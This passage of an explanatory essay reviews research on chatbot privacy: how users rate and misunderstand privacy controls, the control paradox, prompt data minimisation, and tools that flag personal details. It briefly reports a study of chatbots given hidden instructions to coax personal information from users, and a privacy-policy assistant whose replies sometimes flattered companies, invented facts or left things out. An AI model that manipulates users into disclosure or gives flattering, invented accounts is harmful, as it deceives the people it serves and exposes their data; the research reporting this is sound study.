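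Participants rated on a seven-point scale how each control would change their willingness to use the chatbot and their sense of protection, compared with not having the control. The table gives odds ratios comparing each control with "delete conversation". A ratio of 0.25 means that the odds of a rating at or above any given point were a quarter of the odds for deletion. For example, if half of the participants gave deletion at least a 6, only about a fifth would give the other control at least a 6. An asterisk marks a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

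| Control | What the user can do | Willingness to use | Perceived protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete conversation | Permanently delete chosen chats | 1 (comparison) | 1 (comparison) |
| Delete account and data | Delete everything at once | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Require a second login step | 0.40* | 1.05 |
| Anonymous chat | Keep a chat out of the account history | 0.71 | 0.62* |
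| Access and sharing | Choose whether chats are private or public | 0.42* | 0.45* |
| Optional login | Use the chatbot without an account | 0.46* | 0.38* |
| Local-only processing | Run the AI on one's own device | 0.25* | 0.35* |
| Memory switch | Stop the chatbot from recalling past chats | 0.40* | 0.32* |
| Training opt-out | Decide whether chats train the model | 0.31* | 0.25* |

The training opt-out came last for protection, but a control can score far below deletion and still reassure people somewhat. Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that a control "decreased" willingness or protection, but the ratios support this only in comparison with deletion, not with having no control.

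Participants were right to value deletion, because OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it. They rated the second login step as protective as deletion, and many explained this by describing people close to them, such as a "snoopy spouse" or relatives who know the phone's password. In the invented figures for the blood test, the largest part of the expected loss came from someone the user knows opening the chat on the user's device. However, a second login step does little against that person if the app stays signed in.

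Other ratings fit less well. The study described the opt-out only as a choice about training, so participants could not have known that opting out also shortened data retention at Anthropic in 2025. Running the AI locally keeps a chat away from the provider's reviewers and databases, yet it received the lowest willingness rating.

The participants were imagining these controls, and people in real distress may pay less attention to them. Everyone in the sample already used chatbots for emotional support, so the study leaves out people who stay away because they worry about privacy.

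### What people think the settings do

Many participants did not understand the two controls they rated lowest. Thirty-three expressed confusion about local processing. One thought it meant "the option to pick up the convo on another device", another thought it made the chatbot faster, and a third thought it decided whether the chatbot could use knowledge from the cloud. Some who understood it worried that a chatbot cut off from the cloud would be less clever, a fair concern because the strongest models run on providers' computers.

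People were unsure whether their chats would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Some feared that their words would appear in other people's conversations, though there is little public evidence that this happens. Only 14% of the people who rated the training opt-out had used one in a conversation about their feelings, compared with 4% for local processing and 46% for deleting a chat.

British users show similar gaps. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, found that people made little use of privacy controls and that many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do. A survey of 3,270 British adults by Grosse and Ebert (2025) found that many did not know how companies used their data or that they could opt out. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites interviews in which users assumed that a chatbot works like a search engine, which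 resembles the explanation in the Scottish guidance for civil servants.

The Duke study also found that reading about a control can alarm people. Many participants had not considered that a company might train on their chats until they read about a way to stop it. One feared that the chatbot would use their words in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". After reading about sharing settings, another 35 or so worried about making a chat public by accident, and one would have preferred a chatbot that could not share chats.

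Like the readers in Innsbruck who learned of precautions about mobile phone masts, these people took a precaution as a sign of danger, though with chatbots the alarm is partly justified. Participants who learned about training from the opt-out learned something true, but their fear was exaggerated if they concluded that the model would recite their secrets to strangers.

This is a problem for calibrated guidance, which has to mention settings to explain them. Advisers can reduce it by describing what a setting achieves. Kwesi and colleagues suggest replacing "Local-only Processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device", but they did not test the new wording. It would probably have prevented the three misreadings above.

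### Privacy resignation

Privacy resignation is the belief that no setting or precaution gives real protection. Kwesi and colleagues found it in 59 of their participants, or 16.7%. One pointed out that deleting a Facebook account doesn't make Facebook delete its copy. Another, who called protection "just a word, not a guarantee", stated the worst-case rule almost word for word, sharing only what they were "comfortable with everyone on the face of the planet knowing".

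All 59 had qualified for the study by using a chatbot for emotional support at least monthly, so believing that nothing protects a chat had not kept them from a very personal use of chatbots. They may still have been very careful about what they typed, but it is unclear how much they held back. A third resigned participant thought deletion was useful only for hiding an "AI girlfriend" from a wife.

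Resignation is different from doubt. About a third of the participants (121 people) questioned whether the controls would work as promised, and the 2025 court order against OpenAI gave them some reason to. Someone who thinks a deletion will probably work still has a reason to try it, but a resigned person doesn't.

The study doesn't show that worst-case advice causes resignation, because participants rated controls and nobody asked them what advice they had received. Their explanations mention Facebook and a general distrust of companies, which would exist without any adviser. Still, the advice to "treat it as public" confirms what this sixth of the sample already believes.

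### Knowing more and doing the same

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. The participants varied widely in how much they knew about companies' data practices, and those who knew a lot were not reliably more worried or more careful. This gives reason to doubt calibrated guidance's assumption that people who know more will protect themselves better.

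Many kept using chatbots because they had few alternatives. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, another could not pay $200, and others did not want to burden their friends. One woman, who assumed companies would use her data anyway, said, "Let me use it for my advantage." Vecchione and colleagues conclude that warnings will not change much because such people lack options more than information.

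The interviews support a narrower conclusion, because a well-informed person may reasonably accept more risk when a chat replaces help they can't afford, which makes B in the cost-loss rule large. Continued use is therefore a poor test of whether knowledge helps. Better evidence would be whether informed people leave out names, delete old chats or avoid particular subjects, but 18 volunteers are too few to settle that. The interviews do show what these users would lose by obeying the worst-case rule, since much of what they typed was material they would not tell another person.

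Several participants had tried to act on what they knew by choosing Claude over ChatGPT. One, who followed companies' privacy policies closely, used Claude for almost everything related to mental health, partly because of the "better data privacy protections that Anthropic provides". Vecchione and colleagues say the choice was based on the protections Anthropic stated "at the time". Anthropic changed its training default in September 2025, so anyone who had chosen Claude before then and never looked at the new setting was relying on an outdated policy.

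### A chatbot that promised to forget

What people believe a chatbot remembers and stores can affect how comfortable they are telling it about themselves. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested this with 127 Americans, who each had two short conversations with a chatbot, about a day apart. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they said. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a companion that would remember them and get to know them better, and it displayed the first conversation on screen during the second.

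Each participant had one conversation about feelings, including loneliness and broken relationships, and one about facts, such as favourite books and recipes. Half started with feelings and half with facts. After each conversation they rated their comfort, honesty and enjoyment on seven-point scales.

Overall, people's comfort did not differ clearly between the two chatbots. When the first conversation was about feelings, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.92) than with the companion (5.20). When the questions about feelings came second, the gap in comfort was too small to rule out chance, and people enjoyed the companion more. People wrote somewhat longer answers about feelings to the stranger, 86 words against 73, but this difference could also be chance. Honesty ratings were the same.

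Cox and colleagues didn't include a chatbot that made no mention of memory, because people would have brought their own assumptions about what it remembered. Without that comparison, the result could mean that a promise to forget makes people more comfortable, that a promise to remember makes them less comfortable, or both. Most real users bring such assumptions too, so the experiment can't show how either promise would change ordinary behaviour. It also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how sensitive their disclosures were.

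The participants' comments show the danger of a misleading promise more clearly than the ratings do. One wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another felt they could be honest because they believed nobody was collecting or saving their thoughts. In fact, the researchers logged every message from both groups to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read the contents.

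OpenAI's Temporary Chat is similar in that the company can store conversations the chatbot won't recall. An adviser who says "use a temporary chat, it won't be remembered" would be repeating the experiment's script. "It won't appear in your history, but the company may keep it for a month" is calibrated and only a few words longer.

### The control paradox

The control paradox is the finding that people who feel in control of their information may disclose more of it and end up more exposed than before. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2012), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compared such people to drivers who wear seat belts and then drive more recklessly. They tested the effect in three experiments with university students.

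In the first, 132 students answered questions about their lives for a new campus networking site. Some learned that the site would definitely publish their profile, and others that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The random draw halved the chance of exposure but took the decision to publish away from the students. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions when publication was uncertain and 80.8% when it was certain.

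The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who would see the profiles. Students held back more if faculty could read their profiles, but the difference was smaller when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over releasing information distracted the students from who would read it.

The third asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. One group learned that answering a question meant allowing the researchers to publish the answer. Other groups could answer and then tick a box to allow publication. These groups allowed the researchers to publish more, and students with a separate box for each question allowed the most. In one group the boxes also covered gender, age and country of birth, which made the students much easier to identify, and every student in it ticked them all.

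Brandimarte and colleagues explain the results by separating the release of information from other people's later access to it and use of it. People decide what to release, so they pay attention to that and neglect access and use, which they can't control. A chatbot's settings could have the same effect. A user who switches off training may feel that the chat is protected, even though reviewers could still read it, a copy is still stored, and someone could see it on an unlocked phone.

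The main objection to reassuring calibrated guidance is that readers who learn that some risks are small, and that certain settings reduce them, may type things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. In the Duke study, 116 people, about a third, said that privacy controls would let them be more open or honest. One said that being able to delete everything would give them "the freedom to literally say whatever I want". Forty people expected to open up more but doubted that the controls would work.

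If a setting really lowers the chance of exposure, the cost-loss rule allows a person to disclose more, and a fuller account of a symptom may bring a better answer. Users are harmed when their feeling of safety grows more than their protection. On the invented figures for the blood test, opting out of training at OpenAI lowers the expected loss by a twentieth of a cent. If the user then feels safe enough to add details that raise every possible loss by a tenth, the expected loss rises by about 23 cents. The same reaction to Anthropic's opt-out in 2025 would still have left them about a dollar better off, because shorter storage greatly reduces the risk from a breach.

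The experiments are also limited as evidence about chatbots. The students were filling in surveys, and in the first two the answers were meant for a public profile, so publication was partly the purpose. A person asking a chatbot about a blood test gains nothing from publication. The random draw may also have put students off just because it was odd, though those in the second experiment did report feeling less in control. Brandimarte and colleagues say there is no objective standard for whether the students revealed too much, and their experiments showed only that the students responded to the wrong things.

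The first experiment is also a problem for the worst-case rule. Students who believed that publication was certain disclosed more than those who thought it had a 50% chance. This shows that being certain of exposure doesn't silence people who accept the audience. It doesn't mean that "treat it as public" would make chatbot users type more, because the students had agreed to a public profile, while the rule is a warning.

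Reassurance can also make people more guarded. Brandimarte and colleagues cite earlier research in which assurances of privacy made people "clam up", while a survey that looked informal drew out more, although the informal look suggested greater risk. In Cox's experiment, some people took the promise to forget as a sign that personal questions were coming. Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) argue in *Gone in 15 Seconds* that simple changes in framing, or a distraction, can cancel the effect of a privacy notice. An adviser therefore can't predict from a sentence's accuracy whether it will make readers bolder or more guarded. It is probably safest to name the setting and what it doesn't cover, for example "this stops training, but anyone who unlocks your phone can still read the chat". That wording is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on chatbot users.

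### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly given chatbot users a worst-case rule or calibrated advice and then compared what they typed and believed. Among the closest experiments, *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) randomly assigned 188 people to different tools for editing an interview with a chatbot after it had ended, but gave none of them either kind of advice.

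*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three AI models with four sets of hidden instructions. The chatbots that drew people out through friendly, social conversation collected the most personal information, while users continued to see little risk. Any advice against sharing has to work despite this encouragement. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis argues that it usually can't, because telling users not to share sensitive information is an incomplete answer while the product keeps encouraging them to share it.

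A direct trial would not be large or difficult. It would need at least three groups, one given the rule, one given calibrated guidance and one given no advice. Without the last group, a difference between the other two could mean that one kind of advice helped or that the other did harm. If the true share of people who left their name on a document was 50% in one group and 60% in another, a trial with about 385 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Grosse and Ebert's survey had almost three times as many people as the whole trial would need.

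The choice of measurements would matter more than the numbers. Researchers would have to record what people did and understood, including the useful questions they gave up asking, and check some weeks later whether people were still following the advice.

The hardest part of a trial of privacy advice would be honesty towards the participants. Researchers have to keep what people type in order to measure it, and telling people so may change what they type. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) dealt with this by not telling participants at first that the study was about privacy. In a trial of privacy advice, the advice itself would reveal the subject to everyone who received it.

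## Help at the moment of typing

A program that checks a message before the user sends it can give advice specific to that message. It can highlight a name or phone number and offer to remove it, which neither a blanket rule nor a guide to privacy settings can do. Removing a detail is worthwhile if the chatbot's answer is still good without it, and researchers have measured how often that happens.

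### What a prompt can do without

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least a person can reveal to a chatbot and still get a good answer. They took 315 open-ended prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, keeping only prompts with a clear task and at least three kinds of personal detail. They added 218 multiple-choice questions on medicine and law. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked details in each prompt such as names, places, dates, employers and illnesses. The search program could keep a detail, make it vaguer (turning "New York" into "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a label.

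The program first changes one detail at a time, with the rest unchanged. If deleting the detail and making it vaguer both worsen the answer, the program keeps the detail as it is. It then starts from the most heavily edited version that the first step allows. If the answer to that version isn't good enough, the program restores a little information at a time, trying the least revealing version first, and stops at the first version that works.

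For open-ended prompts, the program first replaced any labels in the new answer with the real details, so a letter that began "Dear [NAME1]" was not penalized for the label. GPT-4o then compared the new answer with the answer to the original prompt and judged whether it still dealt with everything the user had asked. On multiple-choice questions, the chatbot had to pick the right option five times out of five.

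Here is an invented prompt: "I'm Anna Keller, 46, from Leeds. I take methotrexate, and my ALT is 180. What could explain that?" Methotrexate, an arthritis drug, can raise ALT, a liver enzyme. The first step might go like this.

| Detail | Answer if the program deletes it | Answer if the program makes it vaguer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | As good | As good | Delete |
| 46 | As good | As good | Delete |
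| Leeds | As good | As good | Delete |
| methotrexate | Misses the likely cause | Misses the likely cause ("a medicine") | Keep |
| ALT of 180 | Cannot tell what needs explaining | As good ("a raised liver enzyme") | Make vaguer |

The second step begins with "I take methotrexate and have a raised liver enzyme. What could explain that?" The chatbot can still name the drug as the likely cause, so the search stops. If the original answer had also explained how urgent the result was, this version might not be enough, and the program would try adding back one detail, such as the exact figure.

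The table below shows what the search achieved on the open-ended prompts with four of the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

| Model answering the prompt | Details deleted | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Stronger models are better at filling in missing information, so the models people use now probably need even fewer details than GPT-5 did. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs most of the details, but it is small enough to run on the user's own device.

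GPT-5 needed some kinds of detail much more often than others. In the larger of the two collections, it could do without 94% of the names, 96% of the employers and other organisations, and all 24 of the email and web addresses, but only 69% of the places and 78% of the dates and times. For example, someone planning a trip can leave out their name but has to give the destination.

Most names and account numbers are therefore like the password, and both the worst-case rule and the cost-loss rule exclude them. The rules differ on facts the chatbot needs to answer the question. If Anna Keller follows the worst-case rule and doesn't mention methotrexate, she won't find out that it may be causing her result.

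Such facts are more common than 5.7% suggests, because that figure is a share of details, not prompts. The open-ended prompts contained about six details each, and GPT-5 needed roughly 115 of the 2,009 details. If each of the 115 came from a different prompt, more than a third of the prompts contained a detail that had to stay.

The medical results need more caution. GPT-4.1 still picked the right answers to the medical questions when the program had deleted 97% of the health details. A doctor could hardly diagnose a patient with so little information. The questions may have been in the model's training data, a possibility Zhou and colleagues raise for their tests in general, or the answer options may have given it enough of a clue. A person asking about their own blood test has no list of options. On the open-ended prompts, GPT-5 could do without 43 of the 49 health details in the larger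 collection, while Claude Sonnet 4 could do without 32.

The search also can't protect anyone, because it sends the complete original prompt to the chatbot to get an answer for comparison. A practical tool has to predict what the chatbot won't need. When the researchers asked models to predict this in one attempt, most of them made details vaguer when they could have deleted them. GPT-5 selected only 12% of the details in the smaller collection for deletion. A user who asks a chatbot what to leave out is therefore likely to reveal more than necessary. The advice is also useful only if the user asks before pasting in the document.

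### A panel that interrupts

Nezhad and colleagues tested such help on the ten computer science students who, in a first session, had mostly given a chatbot the sensitive details in their tasks. One to four days later, the students did similar tasks with a privacy panel that appeared beside the chat when they tried to send a message containing a person's name, an email address, a phone number, a postal address, a date of birth or a US Social Security number.

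The panel highlighted each detail and let the student replace it with a label or a fake value. For an address or a date of birth, the student could also keep only a vaguer part, such as the state and postcode or the year. Two buttons led to the settings for training and memory. Students could also send the message unchanged.

One student hardly used the chatbot. Of the other nine, three replaced everything the panel had flagged, five replaced some of it and one replaced nothing. Four students also started removing details by hand before sending a message. Nobody had touched the privacy settings in the first session, but with the panel, eight students looked at them and five used at least one.

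Ten students from one university are too few to show how large the effect would be for other people. Every student also had the panel in the second session, so some of the change could come from practice or from guessing what the study was about. The tasks used invented documents, and the researchers built the panel to recognise every detail of those six kinds in them, whereas a panel checking real messages would miss some.

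If a tool flags only some sensitive details, some users may assume the rest of the message is safe. The students' panel was designed not to flag health or financial information, and a note told them that its list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for other sensitive details and removed them. Four more noticed some, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing.

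Settings had a similar effect on one student, who switched off training and memory and then stopped replacing details because the company had promised not to train on the chats. This fits the control paradox, since neither setting would stop a provider from storing the message. Another student said they would opt out of training but left it on after reading an explanation that the researchers had modelled on ChatGPT's. According to Nezhad and colleagues, ChatGPT's wording stresses the benefits of sharing and does not immediately mention the risks.

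*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* reports surveys of the students taken at least a week before the first session and at least a week after the second. In the first survey, all ten wrote that people can protect sensitive information by leaving it out of the chat, and one added that this was "kind of obvious". But most of them didn't follow this rule, the safest one, in the first session.

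The students did learn one method, replacing individual details with labels or fake values. Three mentioned it before the study, and all ten did afterwards. Their views on what counts as sensitive and why it needs protection changed little. Two opened the panel's explanations, and one read part of them. As with Chrome's connection warning, a well-timed interruption changed people's behavior more than their understanding.

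Two students found the panel tedious when it kept flagging names they didn't consider sensitive. If a panel interrupts 20 messages a day for three seconds each, it takes up 365 minutes a year, the same as the daily check of web addresses that Herley thought was not worth the trouble. Every student handled at least one kind of detail the same way each time, for example by always removing Social Security numbers. A tool could reduce interruptions by applying the worst-case rule to such numbers automatically and asking only about details the answer might need.

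*Rescriber* (2024) describes an earlier tool that works alongside ChatGPT in the browser and uses a language model to find personal details. The user decides whether to delete each one or make it vaguer. Nezhad and colleagues report that people who tried it tended to delete details the task didn't need and make them vaguer when the chatbot needed some context.

Removing too much detail from a prompt can make the answer worse, as one example in *Rescriber* shows. A user wanted help replying to an email, and the GPT-4o version of the tool replaced the sender's name and contact information with a single label. The reply began "Hi [Sender's Name]", and the reply to the unedited email was rated far better in content. When a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, chose the details to replace, the reply to the unedited email was rated only slightly better. One example isn't enough to tell which model edits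 better.

### Asking an AI to explain a privacy policy

Some people want to know what a company does with their messages before deciding what to write. An AI assistant could read the company's privacy policy and answer their questions right away. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, tested a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to do this. It rates each website's policy with a green, yellow or red smiley and answers questions in a chat window.

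Twenty-two people in two German cities used it on a news site, PayPal, four online bookshops and sites of their own choice. They asked 368 questions, and the researchers found problems in 60 of the replies, or 16%. The table sorts these by their effect on the reader.

| Problem | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 37 | The user asked how the policy explained something, and the reply only pointed to "the relevant sections" |
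| Flattering language | 12 | TikTok shares data with "trusted partners" |
| Invention | 5 | PayPal has outside audits of how it anonymises data, which its policy doesn't mention |
| Misread question or mixed message | 6 | PayPal does not collect only the data it needs, but takes measures to do so |

Of the 37 replies with something missing, the assistant left out relevant information in 12 and was too general in eight. In the other 17, it lacked the text it needed because the extension had collected only part of a policy or had lost the policy's links and layout.

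Omissions are probably the most harmful of these problems. A reader can ask who the "trusted partners" are, but has no reason to ask about an exception that the reply never mentions. Inventions were rare, though one reply recommended a service with worse privacy. The count of five is conservative, because the researchers did not include cases where the assistant filled a gap in a policy from general knowledge and happened to be right.

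Participants said they understood the policies better and thought more about privacy, but the researchers didn't test their understanding. The researchers warn that people may rely too much on the assistant and feel protected by it. The smileys also affected people's feelings. One participant who had never cared about privacy policies said a sad face "does something to me emotionally".

The team then changed the assistant so that it had to find the relevant passages in the policy before answering and say when it found too little. They tested the new version on 339 of the original questions in Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*. It answered 196, and 185 of those answers were correct and faithful to the policy. None contained invented information or flattery.

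In exchange for this improvement, the assistant left 143 questions unanswered. In 87 cases the refusal was reasonable, because the policy was vague or did not cover the subject, and in another 13 the extension had collected only part of the text. In most of the remaining 43, the assistant failed to find the right passage. For example, when asked about one company's security measures, it missed a sentence listing firewalls, encryption and access controls.

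These results suggest that a user who asks a chatbot about its own provider should have it open the current page and quote the sentence that answers the question, with its date. Otherwise, a model trained before September 2025 could confidently describe Anthropic's old rule on training. The user should then ask about exceptions, because a reply that Claude keeps chats for 30 days after an opt-out could be true and still leave out the much longer periods for rated and flagged chats. If the chatbot finds no answer, the user should try the provider's help pages.

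Neither study tested whether a chatbot describes its own maker more favorably than other companies. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably misread fewer questions and invent less. But a newer model still could not supply text that the extension had failed to collect, and this missing text caused more than a quarter of the 60 problems.

### What the edited message still gives away

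Zhou and colleagues then had two other AI models try to guess the missing details from the edited prompts. The models correctly guessed 3% to 8% of the deleted details, depending on the collection, and 6% to 15% of the details that the program had made vaguer. In the smaller of the two chat collections, they never recovered a name from the edited prompts, although they found names in 90% of attempts on the originals.

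If a guesser had a 5% chance of recovering each deleted detail, and the guesses were independent, it would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one right in a message with six deletions. Many of the correct guesses would be of minor details, such as a city. But the guessers were Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, which current models have long surpassed, and they were given one message at a time. An intruder who copied a whole account could combine a town from one chat with a job from another.

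Users tend to underestimate this. One student in the panel study copied an insurance document starting just below the name and said, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." Zhou and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated what models could infer and often tried to hide information by paraphrasing, which does not work well.

People also disagree about which details matter. Zhou's team made 150 pairs of prompts, each pair containing two edited versions of the same prompt, and asked at least five people which version was more private. Agreement was below 80% for more than half of the pairs. A tool with one fixed ranking of sensitive details will therefore protect the wrong ones for some users. For example, a nurse may care most about hiding her employer's name, and a patient about hiding the diagnosis.

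The tool has to read the whole message to find the sensitive parts. The students' panel did this inside the browser. The version of *Rescriber* that ran on GPT-4o had an OpenAI model process the details that the user wanted to keep from OpenAI's chatbot. Any browser extension that can edit a chat can also copy it. If the extension sends the text to its own server, another company could leak the message, as Chat & Ask AI did.

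A small model on the user's own computer avoids that problem but does the job less well. In Zhou's tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B could not produce a usable list of changes. Qwen2.5-7B made 98% of the details in one collection vaguer and deleted almost none. Email addresses and Social Security numbers are easier, because a simple program can recognise them by their format without AI. Such a program would catch many of the details that chatbots need least, but it could not tell whether a question about a blood test also needs the name of a drug. The user would still have to decide that.
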